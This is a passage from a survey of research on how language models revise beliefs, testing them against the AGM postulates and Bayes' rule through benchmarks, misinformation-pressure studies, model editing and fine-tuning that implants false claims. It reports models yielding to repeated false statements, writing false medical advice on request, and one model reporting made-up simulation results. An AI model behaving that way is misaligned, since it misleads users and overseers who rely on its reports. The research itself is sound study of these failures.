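
The other way to avoid the threshold is to test the numbers directly against Bayes' rule. For two hypotheses A and B, the rule is:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

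The ratio in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours A over B. A tester can compare a model's final odds with the odds that follow from its own earlier numbers, but this tests only the model's consistency. In a problem where the correct odds are known, the tester can compare the final odds with those instead.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took the first approach with models from five families that had been trained only to predict text. In one item, the possible endings to "My favourite author is ..." included Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and the evidence was "I prefer reading social observers". Separate copies of the model gave the probability of each ending with and without the evidence, and the probability of the evidence given each ending. Over 6,460 such comparisons,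 Imran and colleagues measured how closely the change in log odds matched the change implied by the model's own likelihoods.

| Largest model in each family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope (1 is ideal) | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
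| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |

Larger models generally did better, but all of them updated too little. With a slope of 0.48, a model that should multiply its odds by ten multiplies them by about three. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that these figures reflect the probabilities a model assigns to continuations of a text, which may not be the probabilities it would act on.

The paper's main result depended on the choice of measure. An earlier abstract used the average size of the error and reported that larger models were *less* coherent. By that measure, a model that gives every word the same probability scores perfectly, because its expected and actual updates are both zero. Tests of the AGM postulates have the same problem with an agent that always suspends judgement.

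In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models against correct answers. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters and further training to follow instructions. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the answer options, so the models could not reason first. In one task, a model saw 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next flip after each one. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

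In another task, the models saw 50 film ratings from an unknown user and had to work out which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of one more film. Samanta and colleagues measured the share of probability that a model put in the wrong place. For the user's type, this share fell from 61% in the smallest Llama model to 45% in the largest. For the predicted rating, it rose from 28% to 53%. Some gap from the Bayesian calculation was inevitable, because it used each type's full rating distributions while the models received only the averages. But the larger models' better estimates of the user's type didn't lead to better predictions. An AGM tester who asked only about the type would have missed this, because the fault is in how the two beliefs relate.

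Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, elicited 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's poker hand from Llama 3.1 70B. The beliefs were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and the opponent's bets together implied. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found that models' estimates often got worse after they received extra information.

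Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tried several ways of giving models evidence about a fixed set of four hypotheses, and compared each result with the product of the model's own priors and likelihoods. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation. This suggests that the models' own probabilities were wrong, so combining them correctly led to worse answers.

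### What reasoning and tools change

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning (text a model writes for itself before it answers) on two tasks. In a game of twenty questions about animals, they checked each model against its own likelihoods. In an invented world of proteins, with eight classes and six possible experiments, they gave the model all the probabilities and checked it against the correct answer.

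Without reasoning, all five models tested departed far from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence. Each ended with a probability for the true answer at least 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The three models that could also reason improved greatly when they did. In the simpler protein task, they came close to the exact answer however many experiments they had seen, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In twenty questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

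A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but when it couldn't run one, it sometimes reported made-up results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence of what a model can do with time and tools. Reasoning doesn't always bring a model closer to Bayes' rule, though. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that it moved models towards the strategies people use, which depart from the optimum in their own ways.

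Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books in forecasts about politics, technology and other subjects. They used ten scenarios for each of three requirements: the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to one, an event must be at least as likely as any event that implies it, and equivalent events must have the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and requirement produced Dutch books in more than half the scenarios. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced Dutch books in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one.

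They think that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation to keep their answers consistent across separate conversations. The count probably exaggerates the problem, since forecasts of 61% and 62% for the same event are enough for a Dutch book. The result is still a problem for an AGM test, which needs separate copies of the agent so that every revision starts from the same state. The tester could have the model write down its credences before saving it, so that every copy begins with the same explicit numbers. The test would then show how the model revises that written record, which may differ from how it would have revised its beliefs without one.

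### Faults that only one standard detects

| What the agent does | Under AGM | Under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Believes many likely things that cannot all be true | a fault | no fault if its credences are coherent |
| Drops a belief because compatible news makes it less likely | a fault | no fault |
| Changes its credences half as much as the evidence warrants | usually no fault | a fault |
| Prefers w2 to w3, w3 to w4, and w4 to w2 | a fault | a fault |
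| Responds differently to equivalent messages | a fault | a fault |
| Learns something to which it gave no credence | must still revise consistently | no rule applies |

Bayes' rule is the better standard for gradual evidence. An agent might be 90% sure that the server is running and lower its confidence to 85% after a slow reply, when it should have lowered it to 80%. No AGM test with a threshold of 75% can detect this mistake, because all three figures are above the threshold. The underreaction that Imran and colleagues measured and the overreaction in the coin task are both mistakes of this kind.

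AGM matters more when an agent has to state or act on plain beliefs. Suppose it writes a plan with twenty steps and is 95% sure that each will work, independently of the others. Its credences may be coherent, but if it treats the whole plan as settled, it is relying on a plan with a 36% chance of success. Closure reveals this mismatch because it requires an agent that believes each step will work to believe that the whole plan will work. The right response may be to stop treating the steps as settled, but a test of the credences alone would not prompt that correction.

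When an agent fails Vacuity by dropping a belief, the tester can use its credences to find out why. If the agent's earlier probabilities implied that the belief would fall below the threshold, the failure reflects a disagreement between Vacuity and the threshold view of belief. If they implied that the belief would stay above the threshold, the agent has failed by both standards.

Bayes' rule is also a weak test when a model's probabilities are extreme. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) took a series of experiments first run on people, repeated them with GPT-4o and Claude, and found that both models' final probabilities were close to those implied by their own earlier answers. But in one of the experiments, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the model had called the evidence impossible under one of the two hypotheses.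 The other hypothesis is then certain whatever the model believed before, so updating correctly is trivial. If later evidence contradicts that certainty, Bayes' rule gives no answer because the conditional probability is undefined, while the AGM postulates still require the agent to accept the new evidence and recover a consistent set of beliefs.

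## Experiments that give language models new information in a prompt

Researchers have also tested how language models revise beliefs that aren't expressed as probabilities. They give a model a few premises, ask whether a claim is true, add to or change the prompt, and ask again.

### A benchmark built on the postulates

The most direct test is *AGM-Bench* (2026), a set of 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios. It tests Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Preservation, along with the Darwiche and Pearl postulates for repeated revision. All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Over several revisions, they kept information that a later message had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new information did not affect. Models trained to reason before answering, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1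 (both from early 2025), did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

A model's performance on Consistency depends on how many questions the tester asks. For *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling and access control, and asked models five to eight related questions about each. Although the premises stayed the same, only 56% of the sets of answers were free of contradictions. This rose to 94% when a logic program checked each answer against the earlier ones and had the model repair any contradiction. Accuracy on individual questions barely changed, so marking each answer separately would not have revealed the improvement.

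The failures on Inclusion and Preservation are harder to interpret because *AGM-Bench* describes both differently from AGM. It describes Inclusion as minimal change, but Inclusion only stops an agent from adding beliefs, and has no effect when the news contradicts what the agent believed. It describes Preservation as the stability of unrelated beliefs, but in the AGM literature the term usually means that an agent keeps all its old beliefs when the news is compatible with them, which is the main part of Vacuity. When the news is not compatible, AGM does not require the agent to keep unrelated beliefs. A model that drops them has a fault worth reporting, but like the forgetful agent described earlier, it may still satisfy all eight postulates.

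The benchmark also leaves out Superexpansion and Subexpansion. A model could pass all six one-step tests and still have the kind of circular preferences that the cycle test detects, in which case no plausibility ordering would fit its revisions.

The tests of repeated revision could fill this gap. Let E be the model's starting state, and let B be compatible with what it believes after learning A. According to C1, hearing the weaker message first makes no difference:

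Bel(E\*A\*(A ∧ B)) = Bel(E\*(A ∧ B))

Success, Inclusion and Vacuity imply that the left-hand side equals Bel(E\*A) + B. The right-hand side must then equal it too, which is what Superexpansion and Subexpansion jointly require. The argument works only if the tester uses copies of the same agent and checks C1 from the starting state and the other postulates from the state after the first message, so it fails if each postulate has its own scenario with its own premises.

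### What other benchmarks test

Most other benchmarks do not mention the postulates, but their scores approximate some of them.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) uses problems from two existing collections of logic puzzles. The model answers a question, sees the premises again with one small edit, and answers the same question. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025) adds or removes facts and rules at each of many turns, and reports that models often fail to stay logically consistent.

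*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses generated conversations about rules that hold by default, like "birds fly". The conversations introduce exceptions one at a time. The categories have invented names such as "Kitylu", so a model cannot answer from memory.

In BeliefTrack, a benchmark from *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model has to work out a hidden rule about numbers or find the fault in an electric circuit. After each piece of evidence, it lists every hypothesis that is still possible. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) built 474 games for *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which a model discovers something hidden by asking questions. In one version, the model receives a false answer to its second question and a correction on the next turn.

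| Change to the prompt | What the model should do | Closest AGM requirement | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fact that settles an open question | draw the conclusion | Vacuity and Closure | Dhanda; Helwe and colleagues |
| Adds a fact that defeats the current answer | accept the fact and change the answer | Success, Closure and Consistency | Dhanda; Sadhu and colleagues |
| Corrects an earlier observation | accept the correction and keep all the other observations | Success, plus an extra rule | Xu and colleagues; Fan and colleagues |
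| Removes a premise | give up whatever depended on it | none for revision, because this is contraction | Dhanda; Helwe and colleagues |
| Adds something that makes no difference | keep the answer | Inclusion and Vacuity | Dhanda; Sadhu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |

An agent that satisfies the AGM postulates could still fail some of these tests. Suppose a model reads in one log that the backup succeeded and in another that the server is running, and then a message corrects the first log. AGM allows the model to give up its belief about the server too. The benchmarks count this as an error because they assume that uncorrected observations still stand, which is a sensible rule for evidence but one the postulates don't require.

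Tests that remove a premise also differ from AGM in how they treat beliefs that depended on it. An AGM belief set does not record which beliefs depend on which, so an agent that gives up the belief that the log records a successful backup may still believe that the backup succeeded. In the benchmarks, the right answer is whatever follows from the remaining premises.

### Answers that should have changed

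Dhanda separates two kinds of error. Inertia means keeping an answer that should have changed, and over-flipping means changing one that should have stayed. Both rates count only episodes in which the model's first answer was right:

- Inertia = P(second answer = first answer | the right answer changed)
- Over-flip = P(second answer ≠ first answer | the right answer stayed the same)

| Model | Episodes | Right before the edit | Right after it | Inertia | Over-flip | "Uncertain" after the edit |
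|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

After the edit, the smallest model always answered "uncertain", which was correct whenever the edit had removed the support for a claim. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time the new premise supported the claim, and wrong every time the edit removed that support or defeated the claim.

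These samples are too small to rank the models. Phi-4-mini's over-flip rate of 10% implies that the answer should have stayed the same in ten of its 20 episodes, so it should have changed in at most ten. The difference in inertia between Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B is therefore at best two out of ten cases against six out of ten, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six. All four models are also very small by current standards, and they had to choose a label without reasoning first. Dhanda claims only that the failure exists and takes several forms.

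Sadhu and colleagues used far more data, with at least 9,000 scored turns for each model. For turns that followed a "yes" answer, they compared the model's accuracy when the new fact supported that answer with its accuracy when the new fact defeated it. The table gives the difference for six of their ten configurations, with default rules in the second column and properties that a category inherits from a broader one in the third. A difference of 1 would mean that the model was always right about supporting facts and always wrong about defeating ones.

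| Model | Default rules | Inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini (with reasoning) | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

With default rules, GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer after only 3.5% of the defeating facts. Reasoning almost eliminated the difference for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons, still showed a large difference. Because each turn depends on the model's previous answers, the models did not all face the same questions. The results also depend heavily on the type of puzzle, so they do not measure a general reluctance to revise.

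After each new fact about default rules, the models also had to say whether it strengthened or weakened the claim. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakened" for 95% of the defeating facts, but changed its answer about the claim only 20% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the models understand the new fact but fail to revise their beliefs. However, a person can reasonably keep a belief while saying that some evidence weakens it. The model's two answers are therefore consistent with each other, even though its answer about the claim is wrong under the puzzle's rules.

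The order of the two questions also mattered. When Gemma 4 31B judged the effect of a defeating fact before saying whether the claim was true, it labelled the effect correctly 26% of the time, compared with 97% in the opposite order. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, the difference between supporting and defeating facts grew from 0.67 to 0.82. These order effects are another reason to put follow-up questions to separate copies.

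The models that Fan and colleagues tested in their games include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two large commercial models from early 2026 that already have successors. The table shows how often each model won the ordinary games, the games with one corrected answer, and the games padded with irrelevant text.

| Model | Ordinary | One answer corrected | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 58% | 70% |
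| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45% | 40% | 44% |
| Qwen3-max | 44% | 36% | 40% |

The game restored the correct information after a single turn, so a player that replaced the false answer would have lost very little. Yet all four models won fewer games, and the correction reduced wins more than irrelevant text did. For GPT-5.4, though, irrelevant text alone caused a drop half as large, so some of the loss may come from any disturbance to the game. Winning also requires good questions and correctly formatted moves, which makes the win rate an imprecise measure of revision. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 316 games because of badly formatted moves and only one by running out of turns.

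### What training repaired

BeliefTrack comes closer to what an AGM test needs, because the model lists every hypothesis it still considers possible. This is like reporting all the worlds it leaves open, which is the information the cycle test uses. Xu and colleagues define three failures:

- Failed Stay: the new evidence is redundant, but the model's list of hypotheses is wrong.
- Failed Update: a correction changes which hypotheses are possible, but the model does not arrive at the right list.
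- Failed Isolation: the model gives the right list from the evidence alone but a wrong one when the prompt also contains irrelevant remarks.

A Failed Stay violates Inclusion or Vacuity if the model's list was right before the redundant evidence arrived. A Failed Update violates Success if the list still includes a hypothesis that the correction rules out. But if the model's only error is being too cautious and keeping too many of the other hypotheses, AGM may allow its answer.

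Xu and colleagues first tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus on 135 number-rule problems with irrelevant remarks, and the models had error rates between 20% and 47%. The main experiment used two smaller models that the researchers could train. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's failure rates on the number task (before the slash) and the circuit task (after it).

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Failed Stay | Failed Update | Failed Isolation |
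|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% / 43% | 60% / 63% | 84% / 95% |
| With instructions for tracking evidence | 49% / 47% | 69% / 64% | 81% / 81% |
| Trained on the number task | 6% / 20% | 8% / 21% | 19% / 35% |
| Trained on the circuit task | 31% / 12% | 34% / 16% | 42% / 16% |

These rates overstate how often the model fails on a single run, because Xu and colleagues ran each problem three times and counted a failure if any run went wrong. If the runs are independent, a Failed Update rate of 60% corresponds to about 26% per run.

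The model's instructions were to keep a list of valid evidence, ignore everything else, and bring back old hypotheses when a correction made them possible again. These instructions had little effect and sometimes made results worse. Training worked much better. The reward was the overlap between the model's list of hypotheses and the correct one (the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one). This training reduced failures by an average of 71% across both models and both tasks.

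The model also improved on the task it had not trained on, so it did more than memorise one puzzle. It also handled irrelevant remarks better, although the training included none. Its general scores in mathematics and knowledge hardly changed.

Xu and colleagues also reduced failures without changing the original model's weights. They measured the average difference between the trained and original models' internal activity just before each answered, then added this difference to the original model's activity on new problems. This reduced Failed Updates by 92% in the number task but only 24% in the circuit task, and the average reduction across all three failures and both tasks was 46%. This suggests that the original model can already do much of the necessary reasoning, at least for number rules.

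When Xu and colleagues asked the original model to rank the hypotheses, it sometimes put a correct one first and then left it off its list of possible hypotheses. The model's apparent beliefs therefore depended on how it was asked about them.

The score for irrelevant remarks depends on what the tester counts as irrelevant. Remarks that invoked an authority to override the evidence harmed performance the most. The model should ignore such remarks in these puzzles because the evidence is complete, but an engineer's opinion about a real circuit is evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much may stop responding to legitimate feedback.

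### Whose beliefs these tests revise

In nearly all of these experiments, the tester supplies the premises. A model can work out what follows from a rule about Kitylus without believing that any Kitylus exist. It could also pass by ignoring its first answer and reading the whole prompt again. A high score therefore shows that the model reasons well from the premises in the prompt, but not that it can give up a belief.

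A tester can distinguish poor reasoning from poor revision by giving the final set of premises to a copy of the model that has not answered any earlier questions. If the copy gets the answer right and the original does not, the original's earlier answer probably caused the mistake. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced 70% to 90% of errors in long conversations to mistakes in the model's own earlier responses, which models tended to repeat even after the user had corrected them. It proposes a form of training that uses the model's answers to single-turn versions of the same problems as a reference.

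An older benchmark, Belief-R, shows how supplied premises can also produce a wrong verdict on the postulates. *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) adapted a task from psychology. The model is given the premises that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish and that she has one, and it concludes that she will study late. It is then given another premise, that she will study late if the library stays open. Most people take this to mean that the library has to be open, so the benchmark counts withdrawing the conclusion as correct. In other items, the new condition is another reason to study, such as having textbooks to read, and the model should keep its conclusion.

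Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 Turbo. The models that were good at withdrawing conclusions tended to be bad at keeping them.

Under AGM, however, the model should keep its conclusion in both kinds of item. In classical logic, "if the library stays open, she will study late" already follows from "she will study late". An agent that already believes she will study late therefore learns nothing from the conditional, and Vacuity requires it to keep its beliefs. A model that took every "if" literally would fail all the items that call for a change and pass all the others. The trade-off may therefore partly reflect how different models read "if", which also caused most of the trouble with the firefighter item in the Cape Town survey. This is more likely because the question asks what *necessarily* follows from the premises. A defender of AGM can reply, as with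 Rott's hiring example, that a reader who infers that the library must be open has learned more than the sentence itself.

A test of a model's own beliefs has to allow for differences in how much models know. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, and tests only whether the model's choice stays consistent as its context grows, so a model cannot fail through ignorance. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also increased the number of logical errors. The AGM postulates also make no reference to the right answer, so this design would suit them better than most of the benchmarks above.

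### Accepting a claim and believing it

The high scores for Success in *AGM-Bench* may show only that the models go along with whatever the prompt contains. Models that do this score well on Success because AGM, as Almeida and Casals put it, assumes full deference to new inputs.

Researchers at the University of Arizona tested how language models respond to false input. They took 100 false statements, from the absurd ("cheese is green") to the obscure, and repeated each one up to 50 times in a conversation. *Study: Generative AI Succumbs to Conversational Misinformed Pressure and Argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) lists the seven models they used: DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These models were old by the time the results appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, since the newest,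 DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025.

According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform*, GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its replies, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in less than 1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 claims at first, but by the fiftieth repetition it agreed with 18.

If a tester treated each statement as the input and applied the Success postulate literally, GPT-3.5 would score best and Claude 3.5 Sonnet worst. Credibility-limited revision avoids this by letting an agent refuse an input. But the fiftieth repetition of a statement contains no more evidence than the first, so a model that gives in at that point is probably responding to the user's persistence.

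Some models also switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim. This violates even the weaker version of Success, which requires an agent either to believe the input afterwards or to leave its beliefs unchanged. A model that accepts a claim and then rejects it when given it again has changed its beliefs without believing the input.

The researchers also argued with the models, using prompts that escalated from polite disagreement to insults. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-3.5 then affirmed the false claims less often, in 2.6% of its replies. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, but that model often replied with sarcasm, which the researchers could not classify reliably.

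Four of the seven models corrected all their mistaken replies when shown them and asked to reconsider, while GPT-3.5 corrected 32%. The models that recovered probably never came to believe the false claims. But their corrections are not conclusive evidence of this, because asking a model to reconsider is a hint that its answer was wrong.

*When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) provides clearer evidence that models can comply with a request without believing what it implies. The models tested could match the brand and generic names of common drugs almost perfectly. The researchers then asked them to write false medical advice that made sense only if the two names referred to different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied in all 50 cases. When the prompt allowed them to refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 times and GPT-4o 31 times, although the prompt contained no new information about the drugs.

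A model's manner can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared models before and after they were trained to be warmer towards users. When the user included a false belief with the question, the warmer versions made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. They also made 6.8 points more errors when the user stated no belief and expressed no emotion, so only about four of the 11 points come from greater agreement with the user.

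More recent chatbots seem to resist at least some false claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda is easier to resist than obscure falsehoods, on which the models in the Arizona study did worst.

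A model that rejected every claim would get a perfect score on tests of this kind, so a tester also has to include true corrections. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests both by trying to talk models out of right answers and out of wrong ones. *BeliefShift* (2026) draws a similar distinction for assistants that track a user's opinions over many sessions, with a score that separates changes caused by evidence from changes caused by the assistant's own bias.

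For an AGM test, the tester could give the same sentence to two copies of the model, once as an entry in a log it has reason to trust and once as an insistent user's unsupported claim. A model that accepts both equally readily is probably just complying. The tester should then check whether the model uses what it accepted. If it agrees that the backup failed but then deletes the original files because a backup exists, it satisfies the Success postulate only in what it says.

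## Changing beliefs by retraining or editing the model

To make a change in belief outlast the conversation, developers have to alter the model's weights. They can fine-tune the model by training it further on new text, or edit it by adjusting a small part of the weights to replace a single fact. The agents before and after the change are then two different models.

A tester can still start every revision from the same state by saving the original weights and training a separate copy on each input. Specifying the input is harder. AGM revision takes a sentence, but training uses examples and a rule for adjusting the weights, so the tester has to decide which sentence the examples express.

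### What an edit should change and what it should leave alone

Editing methods usually work on facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, set out the formula behind a popular family of methods. These methods pick a matrix of weights W and replace it with W + Δ, choosing Δ to minimise

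Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the facts to be changed. For each one, kᵢ is the model's internal representation of the subject, and mᵢ is the output of W that would lead to the new answer. The second sum covers a sample of other facts and penalises any change in how the model processes them. λ sets the relative weight of the two sums.

The first sum is meant to secure something like Success, and the second to preserve other beliefs. Neither covers beliefs that ought to change because of the new fact. For example, if the Space Needle is in London, it is presumably in England, but this follows only given the belief that London is in England. Since the new fact contradicts the model's old beliefs, AGM would allow the model to give up that belief instead of concluding that the Space Needle is in England.

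Inclusion places no constraint on the result when the input contradicts K, as it usually does here, so it does not determine which beliefs should stay. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that almost all evaluations replace a true answer with a false one. The right result of a typical edit therefore depends on a plausibility ordering that nobody has measured. A fact the model has no view on, such as an event after its training ended, makes a cleaner test, because Inclusion and Vacuity then require the result to be exactly K+A.

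Even this test requires the tester to know K. Researchers often check whether an edit left other beliefs unchanged by comparing the edited model's answers with those in a dataset. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 questions from one such dataset to Llama 3 8B before any edit, and its answers agreed with the dataset only about 33% of the time. On the other questions, researchers using the usual test are checking whether the model kept a belief it never had. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the edited model with the original instead. AGM also requires this comparison, because K is the agent's own belief set, whether or not those beliefs are true.

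### Edits with no agreed result

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with treating model editing as belief revision. Several arise because the new fact is consistent with many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else, and there is no agreement on what probability the edited model should give to "Obama is American". The same problem arises if the model learns that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street.

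The right conclusion to draw from a new fact also depends on the model's other beliefs. Suppose every raven seen so far has been black, and the next object examined is a green apple. This proves that all ravens are black if no objects are left to examine, but it is almost no evidence if billions remain. Two rational agents with different background beliefs can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging how it responded to an edit.

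Developers would like to know whether they can overturn even a model's most basic beliefs, but nobody knows what else the model should believe after such an extreme edit. For example, if a model is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and that NASA lied about it. Ordinary cases can be hard too. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much, and averaging the estimates of two opposed groups may give a figure that no expert in either group accepts.

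An edit comes without a source or a conversation, so the model has no basis for deciding whether to trust it, and developers want models to accept their corrections while resisting false claims from users. If an edit doesn't change the model's answers to related questions, the cause might be the editing method, a general inability to stay consistent, or the model's imitation of many different authors. There is also little reason to expect a few steps of training to make a model revise its beliefs rationally. Models learn from fixed collections of text and ratings, and nothing in that training requires them to incorporate new facts over time.

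Hase and colleagues use Bayesian epistemology as their standard because AGM deals only with full belief, and because no theory of which beliefs to give up is generally accepted. They regard the Bayesian approach as the most widely accepted, and cite the argument that Bayesian agents predict and bet better. The approach also suits their examples, since most consequences of a new fact are only probable. But a Bayesian still needs prior probabilities, which are unknown for a real model, so Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer.

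### A test against an exact Bayesian answer

The artificial world contains 100,000 facts based on Wikidata, a public database. Some facts depend on others. For example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship. Hase and colleagues generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world, with some deliberate errors. They then trained a language model with 83 million parameters from scratch on these sentences.

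They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. It begins with one imaginary observation of every possible answer and adds the real ones. If the corpus names school u as a person's place of education n(u) times, then:

P(u) = (1 + n(u)) / Σ (1 + n(v))

where the sum runs over all the possible schools v. The probability of an occupation o is an average over schools:

P(o) = Σ P(o | u) × P(u)

In the Bayesian model, an edit counts as further observations of the new fact, either 1,000 of them or just enough to raise its probability to 95%. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates went to school. The Bayesian model's most likely occupation for her then changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited language model did not make this change.

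The table shows how often the language model's answers matched those of the Bayesian model. The last two columns cover only the edits that should have changed the answer to a linked question, as in the Coates case.

| Question | All edits: before | All edits: after | Linked answer should change: before | Linked answer should change: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
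| A linked fact about the same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation, for another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| The linked relation, for another subject | 92% | 92% | 98% | 98% |

The edits worked and did not affect other subjects, but they almost never produced the right change in a linked fact. The 76% figure for all edits seems high only because at least three quarters of them left the linked answer unchanged.

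The 1% result does not violate the AGM postulates. A person's school does not logically determine their occupation, so an agent that learns Coates went to a different school may keep believing that she was a producer. The experiment did find one AGM violation, a failure of Closure. After an edit, the model gave a high probability to the new sentence but not to the claim that the same sentence "is true". Editing was only part of the cause, because the average error on this check was already 0.40 before editing and rose to 0.52 afterwards. The model seems never to have learned what "true", "not", "and" and "or" mean.

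These are 2024 results for one editing method and a very small model, and Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better.

### Later tests of edited and fine-tuned models

Later work found similar problems in much larger models. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) uses logical rules to derive what should follow from an edit, and reports that models do much worse on these consequences than on the edited fact. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that some earlier scores were also too high, because researchers often supplied the earlier words of the correct answer while scoring each later word. Every method the paper tested did worse when the model had to write the whole answer itself.

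Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tried a simpler check. They edited models to say that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux was English instead of French, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models answered "English". All nine editing methods failed on such questions across all four datasets. When the researchers instead edited the models with "is not English", the models still completed "is" with "English". Two contradictory inputs therefore led to the same beliefs, so at least one of the edits must violate Success or Consistency. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit ties the name to the word "English", mostly regardless of the words in between.

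Fine-tuning can implant a belief more deeply than prompting or editing. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods: a persuasive prompt, a leading editing method, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the claim were true. They then gave the models tasks where the claim mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F. Edited models did badly throughout. Prompted models used the claim but often abandoned it when challenged, while fine-tuned models usually both used and defended it.

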